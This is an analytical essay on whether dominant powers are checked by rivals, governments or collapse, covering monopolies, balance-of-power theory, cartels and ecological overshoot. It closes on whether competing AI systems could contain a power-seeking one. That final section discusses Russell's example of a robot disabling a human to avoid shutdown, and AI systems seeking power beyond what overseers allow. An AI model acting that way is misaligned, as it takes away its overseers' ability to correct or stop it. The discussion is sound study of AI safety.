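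His decision depended on which apps compete with Meta's. Only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, went to posts from friends. They mostly watched videos, many of them from strangers, as they would on TikTok or YouTube. With both of those apps counted in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent, far below what courts treat as a monopoly. The FTC's own expert estimated that Meta's share was 54% even without YouTube, and it appeared to be falling.

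The AI that mattered in this case was TikTok's recommendation algorithm, not generative AI. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, used it to choose videos that would interest each viewer, whoever had made them. This weakened one of Meta's main advantages, because a newcomer no longer needed to know who a person's friends were. Meta responded by copying TikTok's format. Boasberg remarked that his 2021 and 2022 rulings on the case had not even mentioned TikTok.

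Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had been a monopoly earlier. The statute the FTC relied on applies only to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the agency had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. If competition arrives before a case ends, the FTC therefore cannot use that statute against past harm, however long it lasted. *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the agency has asked an appeals court to revive the case.

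TikTok is good evidence that a new product can weaken a powerful network, but its start was unusual because its parent company, ByteDance, had already grown large in China, where the government blocks Facebook. A start-up that had to grow in Meta's own market might have run out of money or sold itself to Meta, as Instagram did.

### Which check was decisive?

Among the seven companies in the table, governments did most to weaken the East India Company and AT&T, and new products did most to weaken IBM and Microsoft. Rivals did most to weaken the other three, although Standard Oil's and De Beers's rivals needed large new discoveries first. These are judgements, and someone who gave more weight to the Texas prosecutions could reasonably attribute Standard Oil's decline mainly to government.

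Abundance threatened these monopolies more often than shortage did, because new oil fields and diamond mines were too large for the dominant company to control. None of the monopolies ended because of a shortage. The East India Company came closest when it ran out of money, but the government rescued it.

Growth in demand can have a similar effect. The aluminium company Alcoa had little competition before the Second World War, partly because one factory could process enough ore for the whole country. Crandall reports that American production had grown almost ninefold by 1955, enough to support several efficient producers. Alcoa's share had fallen by then, but it was making more than four times as much aluminium as in 1937. Even so, when the government offered its wartime plants to more than 200 companies, only two were willing to pay to compete with Alcoa at every stage of production.

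Governments took some action against all seven companies in the table, but they rarely break up a dominant firm. Crandall found that the US government won or settled 423 monopolisation cases between 1890 and 1996. Only 63 led to a break-up or dissolution, and 60 of those involved mergers or agreements between companies to fix prices or share markets. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

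### The monopolies that nobody remembers

The seven companies can't show how often monopolies fall, because they are famous partly for having fallen or been prosecuted. Suppose a country has had 100 monopolies. Fifty collapsed within five years and left little trace, 30 fell after about 40 years, and 20 are still dominant. A history of great fallen monopolies would cover the 30, and its readers might conclude that every monopoly falls after about 40 years, even though half fell much sooner and a fifth have not fallen.

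The same history could also mislead readers about causes. If governments had brought down 20 of the 30 famous monopolies and none of the 50 obscure ones, readers who knew only the famous ones would credit governments with two-thirds of the declines, when the true figure would be a quarter. The list of mergers from around 1900 is less prone to this problem because it was compiled before anyone knew which companies would last.

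Monopolies that were prosecuted are also easier to study. Much of the evidence on Standard Oil's market share and Google's contracts exists because the government took those companies to court. A dominant company that nobody sues can keep most of its records private, even if it stays dominant just as long.

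## Do rivals unite against a dominant power?

Firms and states can agree to hold back a stronger rival, which no group of species has ever done. The crabs that ate zebra mussels in the Hudson River were only feeding themselves. According to balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics, states reliably hold back a stronger rival. They have no higher authority to protect them, so when one state grows strong enough to threaten the others' independence, the others should build up their own armies or form an alliance against it.

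Foresight could make this check stronger than those in ecology. States can join forces before a powerful neighbour attacks, whereas a virus that attacks the most common strain of bacteria spreads only after that strain has become common. A ruler who expects such an alliance may decide not to attack.

But governments can also foresee that another state might do the fighting. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui lists what threatened states often do instead of resisting. They declare themselves neutral, leave resistance to others, make concessions, join the stronger side or submit.

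### Three rivals and a leader

Suppose a powerful state wants to conquer three weaker ones, each of which values its independence at 100. If none of them fights, the conquest still has a 25% chance of failing. Each state that fights raises that chance by 25 percentage points but loses 30 by fighting.

| States that fight | Chance of stopping the leader | Average result for a state that fights | Average result for a state that stays out |
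|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 70 | – |
| 2 | 75% | 45 | 75 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 25% | – | 25 |

If all three states fight, they are certain to win, and each ends up with 70. But a state that leaves the fighting to the other two gets 75, while they get 45 each. Either of them would then do better by dropping out too, which would give it 50. The last state would also drop out, because it gets 20 if it fights alone and 25 if nobody fights. So nobody fights, and each state ends up with 25 instead of 70. This happens because a state that fights gains only 25 from its own effort, while the other two gain 50 between them.

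A treaty could solve the problem if each state promised to fight only if the others did, because each would then be choosing between 70 if all fight and 25 if none do. But no court can make a state keep such a promise. The leader may also face one rival with much more to lose than the others. A state that valued its independence at 200 would gain 50 by fighting and lose 30, so it would fight even if the other two did nothing.

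The leader can use small bribes to break up an alliance. If fighting cost only 20, each state would choose to fight, but its net gain would be just 5. A bribe of 6 would keep it from fighting.

Real states may not even agree on whom to fear. If several of them are expanding, an alliance against one can help another expand.

### Does balancing prevent dominance?

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, and most of the evidence for it came from there. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern proponent, claimed that "hegemony leads to balance" in every century we know about, where hegemony means one state's control over the others. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) examines whether the theory holds outside modern Europe.

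The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas and East Asia. The researchers examined how states behaved as well as who won, since states might have tried to balance against a dominant power and failed. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

The book also includes a wider count, by decade, of the major powers in different state systems. According to a reader's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book concludes that balancing played a role only about half of the time, which is too seldom to make it a law of history.

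The results depend partly on definitions. Kaufman and colleagues treat a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, so they count the Roman Empire as dominant even though it never subdued Parthia, its powerful neighbour to the east. Fewer cases would count as dominance under a stricter definition. Some of the case studies also cover famous empires, which may be famous because nobody stopped them.

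Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons balancing fails besides the temptation to let others fight. Weaker states could copy the reforms that made the leader strong, but powerful people at home usually stand to lose from those reforms and resist them. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe's balance survived because new powers on its edges, such as Russia and later the United States, kept joining in. New oil fields weakened Standard Oil in much the same way. No new powers can join from outside once the state system covers the whole world.

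### How Qin conquered its rivals

Qin had conquered all the other states of ancient China by 221 BC, after more than three centuries that looked like good evidence for the theory. Hui describes how Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each rose and then declined between 656 and 284 BC, brought down by alliances, overexpansion or internal conflict. An observer in 284 BC could have concluded that no state would ever dominate the rest.

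Qin had been one of the weaker major states. From 356 BC its rulers gave land to all registered men, taxed them heavily, conscripted them and replaced hereditary nobles with officials chosen on merit. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving a major power before these reforms, and 51 of the 95 after them.

Those 51 wars provoked only eight responses by allied states. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that beat it did no lasting damage. Qin won 47 of the wars it started. Its six rivals also attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else. For much of this time it wasn't clear that Qin was the greatest threat. Qi looked at least as dangerous until 284 BC, when an alliance crushed it and removed the strongest obstacle to Qin.

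Qin's rulers also used deception and bribery to divide their opponents. In 312 BC they offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon its alliance with Qi. Chu accepted, and Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu attacked alone in revenge and lost. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the commander wanted his king's throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective alliance formed against Qin again.

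By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the Chinese state system. It had also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that its rivals could not rebuild their armies. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the six remaining states one by one. The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty soon restored a single empire.

### Why Europe stayed divided

European states formed coalitions against the Habsburgs and Louis XIV, and seven more against revolutionary and Napoleonic France between 1792 and 1815. But Hui thinks these coalitions only partly explain why Europe remained a group of separate states, because the early contenders for dominance were also bad at conquest.

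The French kings and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold government offices. They raised armies quickly this way, but both sides ended up close to bankruptcy, with unpaid soldiers who mutinied and officials who kept much of the revenue. They could win battles but struggled to hold what they won. Hui calls the result a balance of weaknesses. They also rarely used Qin's methods on one another. They did not slaughter whole defeated armies, partly because they might need the losers as allies later.

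France came closest to repeating Qin's success after the Revolution, when it introduced conscription, fairer taxes and promotion on merit. By 1810 Napoleon dominated most of the continent. But he depended on allies, who provided half of the 600,000 troops he took into Russia in 1812. Qin had raised an army of the same size from its own people, even though France may have had more inhabitants than all the warring Chinese states together. When the Russian campaign failed, Napoleon's allies could change sides, and Britain, which had better credit than any other state, could pay them to do it.

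Hui points out that mountain ranges and great rivers also separated China's states, which weakens the common explanation that mountains and seas kept Europe divided. She also doubts that differences in weapons or culture explain much. Still, the two regions differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference was decisive. The comparison does show that balancing can succeed for a long time and then fail suddenly and completely.

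### What the theory's defenders say

Some defenders accept the evidence from ancient history but say the theory was never meant to cover it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that it describes Europe, and perhaps other self-contained continents, where a strong army next door can end a country's independence. Leading sea powers are different because they mainly want access to markets. Levy and Thompson found frequent balancing in Europe over the last five centuries, but much less against the leading sea power. When power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it.

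This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the theory applies to fewer cases. If rivals resist only powerful states that seem likely to invade, a state that grows powerful through trade, technology or finance may meet little resistance.

Stephen Walt argues that states respond to threats rather than to power alone. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Walt, 2026), he writes that the world's reaction to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. On this view, a dominant state that behaves moderately could remain dominant for a long time.

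Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), offers another reply to critics: the number of states on each side matters less than whether the leading state is in danger. The historian Paul Schroeder had found that many European states hid from a powerful neighbour or joined it. Elman and Schroeder (1995) debated what that meant for the theory, and Elman called it an important finding that states, taken together, do not balance. But Denmark and Saxony could side with Napoleon without making him safe, as long as Britain, Russia and Austria were willing to fight him.

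Fiammenghi proposes that growing power makes a state safer at first, by attracting allies and deterring enemies. Past a certain point, it alarms others enough to unite them, and the state becomes less safe. If the state keeps growing, it may pass a second point, beyond which no coalition could win and everyone else gives in. Qin seems to have passed that point some time after 257 BC. If Fiammenghi is right, rivals can stop a leader only before it reaches the second point, and a leader that grows fast or hides its intentions could pass it before they organise.

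In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and thought a weak version of balance-of-power theory might be worth saving. In that version, states feel pressure to balance, but this pressure won't necessarily produce a balance. In a post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he writes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions.

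### When competitors cooperate

Firms can also unite, but often they do so against their customers. A cartel is an agreement among competitors to raise prices, restrict output or divide up a market. Each firm may have only a modest share of sales, yet together they act like a monopoly. Competition might therefore fail to restrain powerful firms, or powerful AI systems, if the competitors collude instead.

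The temptation that weakens alliances also weakens cartels. Suppose four firms in a cartel each earn $10 million a year. If one secretly cuts its price, it earns $25 million in the first year. The others then find out, and each firm earns $2 million a year from then on. Over two years, the cheating firm earns $27 million, compared with $20 million if it had stayed loyal. Over four years, it earns $31 million instead of $40 million. A cartel can therefore survive if its members are patient, but a firm that needs money soon may bring it down.

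Following George Stigler, many economists assumed that cheating would usually break cartels up. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared many different studies and found that many cartels last. The average was about five years, but many collapsed within a year, while others lasted five to ten years and some lasted decades. Cheating ended some of them, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. A cartel that raises prices gives outsiders a reason to enter, much as a monopoly does, and when demand shifts, its members have to renegotiate how much each of them sells.

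*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study that shares its title with Easterbrook's essay, examined international cartels and separated those that antitrust authorities ended from those that collapsed on their own through cheating, disagreement or new competition. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up. Those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse on their own, perhaps because a cartel that needs to punish its members is already in trouble. Firms' impatience for money affected whether cartels broke up, as in the example above, but market interest rates did not.

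The risk of a cartel ending for any reason also rose significantly after 1995, when authorities began pursuing international cartels more actively. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* reports that the 1990s cartels in this sample took eight years to break up on average. Some would presumably have lasted longer without prosecution.

Nobody knows how long the average cartel lasts, because most are secret. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects estimates of the share of cartels that authorities uncover, and most of these estimates are between 10% and 33%. The undiscovered cartels could be short-lived agreements that left no evidence or well-run ones that are still overcharging customers.

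### Rivalry and the colonised

European powers fought one another for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. They controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. The balance of power in Europe did not prevent this, because it protected only states strong enough to affect that balance.

Rivalry among European governments probably sped up colonial conquest. Each government feared that a competitor would take any territory it left alone, just as each group hunting a shared herd expects others to kill the animals it spares. Hui notes that Europeans used brutal methods on colonised peoples that they seldom used on each other.

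The rivals cooperated when it suited them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, 14 governments, none of them African, agreed on rules for claiming the African coast. In 1890 European governments agreed in Brussels to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. Rivalry might have helped Africans buy weapons from one power to use against another. The Brussels agreement made that harder, although smuggling continued.

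European efforts to maintain a balance of power among themselves could be disastrous for Africans. Britain, France and Germany accepted King Leopold II of Belgium's claim to the Congo partly because each preferred that the king of a weak country control it rather than a strong rival. Leopold's agents forced people to collect rubber, and a great many people died from violence, hunger and disease, probably millions, though nobody kept a reliable count.

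When the powers did confront each other, Africans rarely gained. In 1898, a few weeks after British-led troops killed around 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. War seemed possible, but France withdrew and the two governments agreed on a boundary between their claims. In the First World War, about 100,000 porters serving the British died in East Africa, most of them from disease. Germany lost its colonies to other colonial powers.

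Rivalry kept any one European power from taking all of Africa, and eventually helped end colonial rule. The Second World War left Britain and France much less able to hold their empires, and independence movements grew stronger. But most African colonies became independent only around 1960, about 75 years after the Berlin Conference.

A few weaker states used the rivalry to protect themselves. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Its kings modernised the government, signed trade treaties with several powers and tried to keep any one of them from becoming too influential. Britain and France both saw the advantage of a buffer between their colonies, and in 1896 they agreed not to send troops into Siam's central river valley. Siam stayed independent but lost much of its territory. In 1893 France had sent gunboats to Bangkok and taken the land east of the Mekong,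 and Britain had advised Siam to give in. Siam later ceded more territory to France and four Malay states to Britain.

Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, bought modern weapons from France, Russia and even Italy, which hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. When Italy invaded, Menelik used these weapons to defeat its army at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. He had also used his growing army to conquer neighbouring peoples, so rivalry among Europeans helped one African ruler to dominate others.

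Siam and Ethiopia had governments that could negotiate, raise taxes and field armies, and more than one power wanted their friendship. Many African societies lacked one or more of these advantages. Europeans could also recruit soldiers from one community to fight another, as the East India Company had done in India. Even at Adwa, many of the troops on the Italian side were Eritrean.

Ethiopia's protection lasted only as long as it suited the major powers. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in the country without its consent. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany, so they imposed sanctions that left out oil. Their effort to balance against Germany led them to sacrifice Ethiopia, which Italy then occupied. Mussolini entered the war on Germany's side in 1940, and British-led troops and Ethiopian fighters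 drove Italy out of Ethiopia the next year.

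## Does collapse count as a correction?

Some dominant actors collapse even with no rival to stop them, because they use up what they depend on. This counts as self-correction, but it is reassuring only if it happens before the worst of the harm. In the earlier example, the predator starved too late to spare the minnows.

### How growth turns into a crash

Overshoot is growth beyond the level that a resource can support in the long run. It happens when the limit takes effect late, usually because the population is living off a store that took many years to build up. The population damages the store while food is still plentiful. When the store runs out, the population crashes, often below the level that the undamaged resource could have supported indefinitely.

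Suppose an island has 1,000 tonnes of lichen, which regrows by up to 20 tonnes a year, and each reindeer eats one tonne a year. The island can support 20 reindeer forever. A herd of 10 that doubles every year passes that number in year three, when it reaches 40. At the end of year five there are 160 reindeer, eight times as many as the island can support, but 780 tonnes of lichen remain and no animal has gone hungry. In year seven the herd needs 640 tonnes and only 500 are left. After that, hundreds of animals have at most 20 tonnes a year to share, and probably less, because lichen eaten to the ground can't regrow at the old rate.

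Some invasive species collapse in this way. If the herd had responded to the limit sooner, it would have levelled off near 20 and left most of the lichen intact.

### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

The best-known example comes from St Matthew, a remote island in the Bering Sea with no people or wolves. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer there as an emergency food supply for a radio station, which it soon abandoned. In 1968 the biologist David Klein, who had studied the herd, published the standard account, which Lee (2023) reprints in *NOTE TO FILE*.

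| Summer | Reindeer | Condition of the herd and its food |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | Thick, ungrazed lichen |
| 1957 | about 1,350 | Very heavy animals, lichen already thin in places |
| 1963 | about 6,000 | Adults about 40% lighter, lichen almost gone from the main winter range |
| 1966 | 42 | No calves, and only one male found |

Nearly all the reindeer seem to have died in the late winter of 1963–64. Klein found their skeletons lying in groups, with no fat left in the marrow, a sign of starvation. He blamed overgrazed lichen, too many animals competing for what was left, their poor condition after the summer, and extremely deep snow. The survivors produced no young, probably because the only male among them was infertile, and the herd died out.

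The role of overgrazing is disputed. *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (Miller, Barry and Calvert, 2005) argues that the weather would have killed the herd even if lichen had still been abundant. Klein had reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 to 60 between 1957 and 1963, an early sign of hunger. Miller and his colleagues traced the 75 to an unrepresentative sample and estimated about 60 in both years. The herd was still growing by 28% a year, and grasses and sedges had spread where the lichen had gone. They also point to caribou in the Canadian Arctic that lost 83% of their number in one icy winter, although their population density was about 1/600 that of the St Matthew reindeer.

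The weather was exceptional. Klein later reconstructed it with two climatologists, and the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes weeks of storms, record snow and a hard crust that kept the animals from reaching "their already depleted food resources". But Klein had noted in 1968 that reindeer on two other islands in the region, Nunivak and St Paul, survived the same winter without a large die-off, although weather stations on both recorded unusually deep snow. This suggests that overgrazing helped turn a bad winter into a near-total loss. The comparison isn't conclusive, because St Matthew may have had worse ice and nobody was there to observe it.

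If Miller and his colleagues are right, the crash wasn't a self-correction, since the same storms would have killed a small, harmless herd. If Klein is right, it was a correction, but it came too late to prevent lasting damage to the lichen. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, compared St Matthew with neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached. St Matthew had 6% as much lichen as Hall Island in 1985 and 12% in 2005, 41 years after the crash. Full recovery would take about another 60 years if the lichen kept doubling every 20 years, or nearly 300 if it kept gaining six percentage points every 20 years. A warmer, drier climate has slowed the recovery.

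### The collapse that probably didn't happen

Writers have often told the history of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, as a human version of the collapse on St Matthew Island. In this story, the islanders cut down their trees while building giant statues, and their population grew to about 15,000, then collapsed in the 1600s amid famine, war and cannibalism. European visitors in the 1700s estimated that only 1,500 to 3,000 people lived there.

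*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota et al., 2024) tested this story with DNA from 15 islanders, probably all born before the 1860s. When a population shrinks to a few people, their descendants inherit many of the same stretches of DNA, and the pattern of sharing shows roughly when the population was small. The genomes indicate that the island's population was smallest around the time Polynesians first settled there, and then grew steadily.

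The researchers also simulated many possible histories. Those in which the population fell by half or more in the 1600s did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no fall at all. A smaller decline is harder to exclude. This is not direct evidence about the trees, which did disappear, probably through both cutting and the rats that the settlers brought, but the islanders seem to have coped with the loss.

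Easter Island's documented catastrophe began in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the islanders. Smallpox then reduced the population to about 110 people. The popular story blamed the islanders' excesses for an earlier collapse that probably never happened, which drew attention away from the one outsiders caused.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

Single cases can mislead in this way, so Marten Scheffer, who also led the 2017 work on inequality, looked with colleagues for a pattern across hundreds of states (2023). They compiled the lifespans of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), an article by members of the team. They repeated the analysis on 291 societies from Seshat, a separate historical database.

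Scheffer and his colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If states don't age, their risk of ending is the same every year. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, for example, a state has a 61% chance of surviving the next century whether it is 10 years old or 300. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk was constant, but Scheffer and his colleagues found that it rose over roughly the first two centuries and then leveled off. The result held when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived, and they allowed for disputed dates by using both early and late estimates.

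This counts against the idea that human institutions become more robust the longer they last, which *Theories and Models* attributes to the essayist Nassim Taleb. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, argues in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and invasions are often only triggers, and that a state's internal condition determines whether it survives them. The BBC article mentions supporting evidence from the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, whose populations took longer to recover from droughts just before each of several collapses. The team suggests inequality, conflict among elites and environmental damage as possible causes, but hasn't tested them.

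The data may exaggerate the effect of age, because states that fell within a few years, like short-lived monopolies, may have left no record. Their absence would make young states look safer than they were. The levelling off could mean that old states stop becoming more fragile, or that the fragile ones have already fallen.

Even if states do age, their endings don't necessarily correct concentrated power. The endings counted in the study include coups that replace one ruling family with another, the loss of government, writing and much of the population, and conquest. When Qin conquered its last six rivals, six states ended and power in China became far more concentrated.

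### Scheidel's four levellers

Wealth is easier to track than power. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the best-known work linking large falls in inequality to catastrophe, the historian Walter Scheidel argues that inequality tends to rise in stable societies and that the large reductions came mainly from mass war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly plagues.

Each of these levels wealth in a different way. Modern mass warfare destroys property and leads governments to tax the rich heavily. In Japan, the share of income going to the richest 1% fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Communist revolutionaries in Russia and China seized land and businesses, and tens of millions of people died as a result. When a state fails, the elite lose the offices, rents and armed protection that made them rich. Plague kills workers but leaves the land intact, so labour becomes scarce. The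 Black Death killed at least a third of the people in much of western Europe, and in the following century real wages in England roughly doubled.

But the same plague didn't help workers everywhere. In Egypt, the military rulers stayed united and kept exploiting the peasants, and in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound peasants more tightly to the land. Scarce labour raised wages only where workers could leave for a better offer, and the higher wages of 1450 didn't compensate the people who had died in 1348.

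The main objection to Scheidel is that peaceful reform has also reduced inequality. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its incomes became much more equal during the twentieth century, as unions grew and voters elected governments that built a welfare state. In the 2000s inequality fell in Brazil and most of Latin America, helped by better schooling, higher minimum wages and cash payments to the poor. Scheidel replies that the threat of war helped push up Swedish taxes too, and that the Latin American gains were modest and perhaps temporary. Switzerland, also neutral, saw much less levelling than Sweden. This is equally consistent with Scheidel's view that neutrality alone brought no great change and with the view that Swedish politics made the difference.

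The economist Daniel Waldenström makes a more basic objection in *Richer and More Equal* (2024). He argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal over the last century mainly because ordinary households acquired homes and pensions, rather than because wars and taxes destroyed large fortunes. Scheidel's case is stronger for the centuries before mass voting and mass education, when large peaceful reforms were rare.

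Even if Scheidel is entirely right, he doesn't describe self-correction. A plague isn't a response to inequality, and he doesn't find that unequal societies reliably cause these disasters. Extreme wealth could therefore last for centuries until an unrelated shock ends it.

### Kemp's curse

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk who worked on the study of ageing states, does think that domination brings about its own end. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he calls a society a "Goliath" if one group controls the rest through violence. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes three conditions that Kemp thinks allow Goliaths to form. There must be resources that are easy to see, store and steal, such as grain. A few people must be able to monopolise the best weapons, as they could with bronze. The population must have nowhere to escape to.

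Kemp argues that these societies then undermine themselves. Domination rewards ruthless people, who compete for status and take more and more from everyone below them. Inequality grows, and those who miss out on high office can turn against the rulers. Several rebellions in imperial China had leaders who had failed the civil service examinations. The rulers also exhaust land and start wars. The society weakens until a drought or invasion it would once have survived can destroy it.

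He also thinks historians have exaggerated how bad collapse was, because most surviving records and monuments come from the elites who lost the most. Peasants who stopped paying taxes to a predatory state could keep more of their food. Skeletons suggest that people in parts of western Europe grew taller after the Roman Empire fell there, which is usually a sign of better nutrition or less disease.

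The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins disputes this picture of Rome, pointing out that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins, which ordinary people had used under the empire, became rare in much of the west after it fell. Heights may have risen because fewer people shared the land, in which case the survivors benefited from a loss of population, as they did after the Black Death. Some people were probably better off, but adult skeletons can't show how many others died in the transition.

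Kemp's central claim is hard to test because nearly every state in the historical record would count as a Goliath. All of them have ended or will end, so their endings alone can't show that domination was the cause. A better test would compare the lifespans of more and less coercive states of similar size. Kemp's account of a more peaceful world before Goliaths also relies on limited evidence. He cites a survey of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 sites that found only one case of mass conflict. But the survey averaged only about seven skeletons per site, and many violent deaths leave no mark on bone.

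Reviewers have also questioned Kemp's remedies, which include citizens' assemblies and limits on personal wealth. *'Goliath's Curse'* (2026), a review on the website Resilience, praises his history but faults him for not identifying the path societies now need to take.

Kemp doesn't expect a modern collapse to bring the benefits he sees in some ancient ones. A Roman peasant could go on farming after the tax collectors disappeared, but most people today depend on distant suppliers for food, fuel and medicine. The rulers of a failing state may now have nuclear weapons. States are also so closely connected that instability in a superpower could set off "a domino effect across borders", as Kemp and his co-authors warn in a passage quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

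### When a collapse leaves room for recovery

Recovery is most likely when a collapse is local, some of those harmed survive out of its reach, and the damage is reversible. The wolves of Coronation Island, Alaska, show how a refuge can help. In 1960 wildlife managers released two pairs on the island, which had many deer and no other large predators. Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* reports that the wolves increased to 13 in four years and ate so many deer that by 1968 only one wolf was left. Some deer survived in rough terrain and dense cover, and could breed once the wolves had gone. Without that cover, the wolves might have eaten every deer before they starved.

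Survivors elsewhere can also recolonise a damaged place. The Pueblo farmers went through several collapses, and their population grew again after each of the earlier ones. Recovery becomes less likely as the damaged area grows, because survivors are further away and more of them are in trouble. A collapse that reached every country at once would leave nobody outside to send food or resettle empty land.

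Whether a collapse can be reversed depends on what the dominant actor has used up. Grass can regrow in a season, but the lichen on St Matthew may need a century or more, and an extinct species never returns. Even when recovery is possible, it can come too late to help the people affected, since a forest that takes 200 years to regrow won't help those who depended on the old one.

These conditions make recovery possible but don't guarantee it. The people of Rapa Nui survived the slave raids and smallpox, and their descendants live on the island today. But after their numbers fell, outsiders took most of the land to raise sheep. Chile annexed the island in 1888, and for much of the next century the islanders had to live in a single settlement while a sheep company ran the rest of the island.

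## Why might competing AI systems contain one that seeks power?

Recovery from a collapse usually depends on survivors who were out of its reach. An AI system that gained control of the whole world might leave nobody out of its reach, so people who expect AI power to correct itself mostly expect other AI systems to stop a power-seeking one before it gains that control. A power-seeking system is one that acts to gain resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its task or its overseers allow.

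A system could seek power without anyone designing it to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an example in a 2019 exchange among AI researchers, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and can disable a human who might switch it off. Even without hatred or a survival instinct, the robot's best plan is to disable the human, however small the risk of being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it's off.

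### Good AIs against bad ones

In a 2015 interview that Elektor quotes, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman said he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He compared this to how people contain a villain, because most people are good and together they are stronger than the villain. He thought this was far more likely than a single AI becoming a billion times more powerful than anything else. His co-founder Elon Musk hoped that AI would develop as an extension of each person, which would spread its power across the whole population.

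Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, proposed a more specialised defence in the same debate as Russell. He thought developers would build safeguards into an AI system's goals, but if those failed, people could use a second machine designed only to neutralise the first. With similar computing resources, he argued, the second machine would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared the second machine to police with authority over AI systems but not over people. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that "protector robots" would deter attacks, since a coffee robot that harmed a human would risk retaliation.

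Russell called Zador's proposal "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, understood the worry to be that the defenders would have weapons and might also have the wrong goals. LeCun's claim about specialisation is also weaker than it sounds. A chess program beats a general chatbot at chess, but a power-seeking system could choose between hacking, persuasion and hiding. A defender would have to be good at countering all of these, so it would be less specialised.

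The science-fiction writer David Brin relies on rivalry more than on good intentions. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026), he argues that the only reliable way people have found to restrain kings, priests and other powerful people is to make them compete and hold one another accountable. Markets, democracy, science, courts and sport all do this. He wants AI systems to be different enough from one another to compete and hold one another accountable too.

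Brin doesn't expect competition alone to contain an AI system that seeks power. He writes that competition soon breaks down unless someone regulates it, and that cheaters constantly threaten markets and democracies. He also sees a difficulty specific to AI, which is that a system could easily divide itself into separate units but might struggle to keep them separate enough to really compete.

### Is a world of many AIs safer?

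Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety research, makes a broader case for a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (Duettmann, 2025). Duettmann thinks people underrate the dangers of a singleton, a single actor able to make the decisive choices for everyone. A singleton could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects, and the prospect of controlling it would attract ruthless people. One accident or theft could be catastrophic. Fewer independent teams would be checking whether the AI was deceiving them, and rival countries might attack before anyone could complete a takeover.

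She accepts that a multipolar world has dangers of its own. More people could use AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, any of the powerful systems might attempt a takeover, and competition could push everyone towards results nobody wants. She therefore asks for safeguards designed in advance, rather than trusting competition to provide them.

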